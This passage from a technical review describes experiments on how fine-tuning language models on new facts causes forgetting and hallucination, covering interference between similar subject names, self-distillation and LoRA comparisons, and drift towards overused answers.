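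Removing the known facts also leaves the model with very few examples of that type of question, so lack of practice could explain some of the loss. A run with equally few known facts would test this. But accuracy on the real facts also fell faster, which lack of practice with one type of question explains less well.

In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model new facts through reasoning questions, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number. They then reworded the questions to find out what carries the damage from one to another:

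| Test question compared with the training question | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identical form | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 5.9% |

Shared words mattered far more than shared meaning. However, the experiment may understate the effect of meaning, because some of the "different meaning" questions changed the meaning very little, for example by asking about an even number instead of an odd one.

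The study links the errors to a change in the model's attention layers. After training on new facts, these layers gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the words around it. Training on known facts had the opposite effect, so the researchers moved the known facts to the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20 percent of the data, accuracy on the invented people was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and higher than with the same data in random order. The comparison covers facts the model knew before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well the model retained the new ones after the final stage.

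### Interference between similar names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, returned to the 2024 experiment to look for the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts such as which country a place is in, 8,000 that it knew and 8,000 that it didn't. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93 percent while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy did not fall, and it ended at 96 percent.

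They considered three explanations. The model might pick up a general habit of guessing. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

To separate these explanations, the team taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names and by about 4 points when they had codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither guessing nor limited capacity easily explains the difference.

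Accuracy on real places also fell more when the names in the new facts were more realistic. The researchers made some names less realistic by replacing one or two of their pieces with pieces of codes, then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points with fully realistic names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 with codes. The drops were larger for the kinds of names whose representations in the original model were more similar to those of real cities.

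Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Let $k_j$ be the model's representation of a new subject, such as Bergadena, and $k_h$ that of a known one, such as Milan. Learning the new answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for the known subject by approximately

$$\Delta s_y(h) \approx \eta \, \big[u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\big] \, (k_j \cdot k_h)$$

Here $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output weights for the two answers, $\bar{u}$ is the average of all answers' output weights, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. The formula has the same form as the gradient account of priming, with subjects in place of contexts.

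Countries were assigned at random whether the places had names or codes, so the answers should have been hard to guess. A name like "Bergadena" may raise the probability the model gives to Italy, which would make "Greece" more surprising than it is after a code, but this seems unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold difference in damage. A surprising answer may therefore do little harm if the model represents its context very differently from everything else.

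### Protecting what the model already knows

The most effective remedy that still let the model learn new facts was self-distillation. The team first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy as a "teacher". They then trained on the new facts with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}\right)$$

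where "student" means the model in training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares this method with several others.

| Training method | Accuracy on other known facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
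| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Leaving out the new facts | 95.8% | — |

Training only the attention layers protected the known facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. This is useful for teaching a format or style, but not for adding facts. Restricting the predictions worked much better than restricting the weights. Ignore-top-k trimming also acts on the weights, but it selects particular changes instead of limiting all of them, so we can't judge from this comparison how well it would work.

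Self-distillation might help less against priming. Kaplan and colleagues found that it worked equally well when the penalty covered only the 76 words or word pieces to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each position. That version protects the ranking of likely answers, such as plausible countries, but doesn't directly limit the probability of a word outside the list. "Vermilion" would probably be outside it both in the hurricane text and after the sand prompt.

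The team also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points below the highest level in any run with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points with attention-only training. That highest level is probably partly luck, because it is the best of many measurements on a test of only 229 questions. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, or about six questions, from the model's starting point. The loss from realistic instruction data was therefore much smaller than the loss from thousands of deliberately chosen unknown facts.

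### Drift towards a few answers

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, come closest to identifying which words replace the lost answers. They used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts, then tested it on 21,036 questions, asking each one ten times with different examples in the prompt.

After training on only ten new facts, the model repeated a few answers more often, and the number of different answers it gave fell from 48,136 to 22,804. In the runs where this happened, "Alençon", the name of a French town, became the most frequent answer, with 9,393 occurrences. The original model's highest reported count was 661, for "Animalia", the animal kingdom. The model also stopped declining to answer, which it had originally done for about 15 percent of the questions.

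The drift was much weaker with larger training sets. After training on 100 new facts, the model gave 49,403 different answers, slightly more than the original model. Much of the drift probably came from training repeatedly on a tiny set, so it is relevant to the vermilion experiments, which also repeat one text many times.

### How many wrong answers come from the new facts?

Pletenev and colleagues also examined facts that the model always got right before training and never got right afterwards. They counted how often the wrong answer was one the model now greatly overused, and how often it was an answer from the new facts. A wrong answer could be counted in both.

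| New facts | Known facts added per new fact | Known facts lost | Replaced by an overused answer | Replaced by an answer from the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 409 | 29% | 4% |
| 50 | 0 | 392 | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 314 | 5% | 11% |
| 500 | 1 | 802 | 1% | 23% |
| 500 | 10 | 1,134 | 1% | 22% |

Most of the lost answers were not replaced by answers from the new facts. In the run with ten new facts, overused answers replaced 29 percent of the lost ones, while answers from the new facts replaced only 4 percent. This drift towards other words is spillover, but a priming score that tracked only the ten new answers would not measure it.

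Even the 23 percent may overstate priming. A list of 500 answers is likely to include common places such as London, and a model that has lost the right answer may sometimes give one of these by chance. To correct for this, researchers could compare the trained answers with an equally long list of similar answers that were not in the training set:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{wrong answers on the trained list} - \text{wrong answers on the comparison list}}{\text{all lost facts}}$$

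An excess near zero would mean that the new answers return no more often than other common answers do.

New answers also turned up on other questions where they were correct, so counting only wrong answers understates the spillover. After learning 500 new facts, the model answered several hundred other questions correctly every time that it had never got right before. For 79 to 84 percent of these, the right answer also appeared among the new facts. The model may have made some useful inferences, but a model that says "London" more often will also be right more often when the answer is London.

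O'Neill and colleagues found a much higher share of intrusions, but only among recently taught facts that the model had lost completely. Long-established knowledge may fail differently.

Neither *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* nor Kaplan and colleagues report how many of the wrong answers came from the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts that some should, because learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. But in their account, damage grows with the number of facts mainly because many small, random changes accumulate, and these could favour any wrong country.

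The researchers already have models that could help settle this. In some runs with a million facts, they used random codes for the answers too, so the model learned a meaningless label as Bergadena's country. Accuracy on real places fell by 41 points, about as much as with real country names. The model could hardly have learned those labels anywhere but from the new facts. If it now gives one as Milan's country, that is priming, and if it says "Spain", the loss has another cause. The researchers could also measure how much the labels' probabilities rose on questions the model still answers correctly, which would reveal priming too weak to change the answer.
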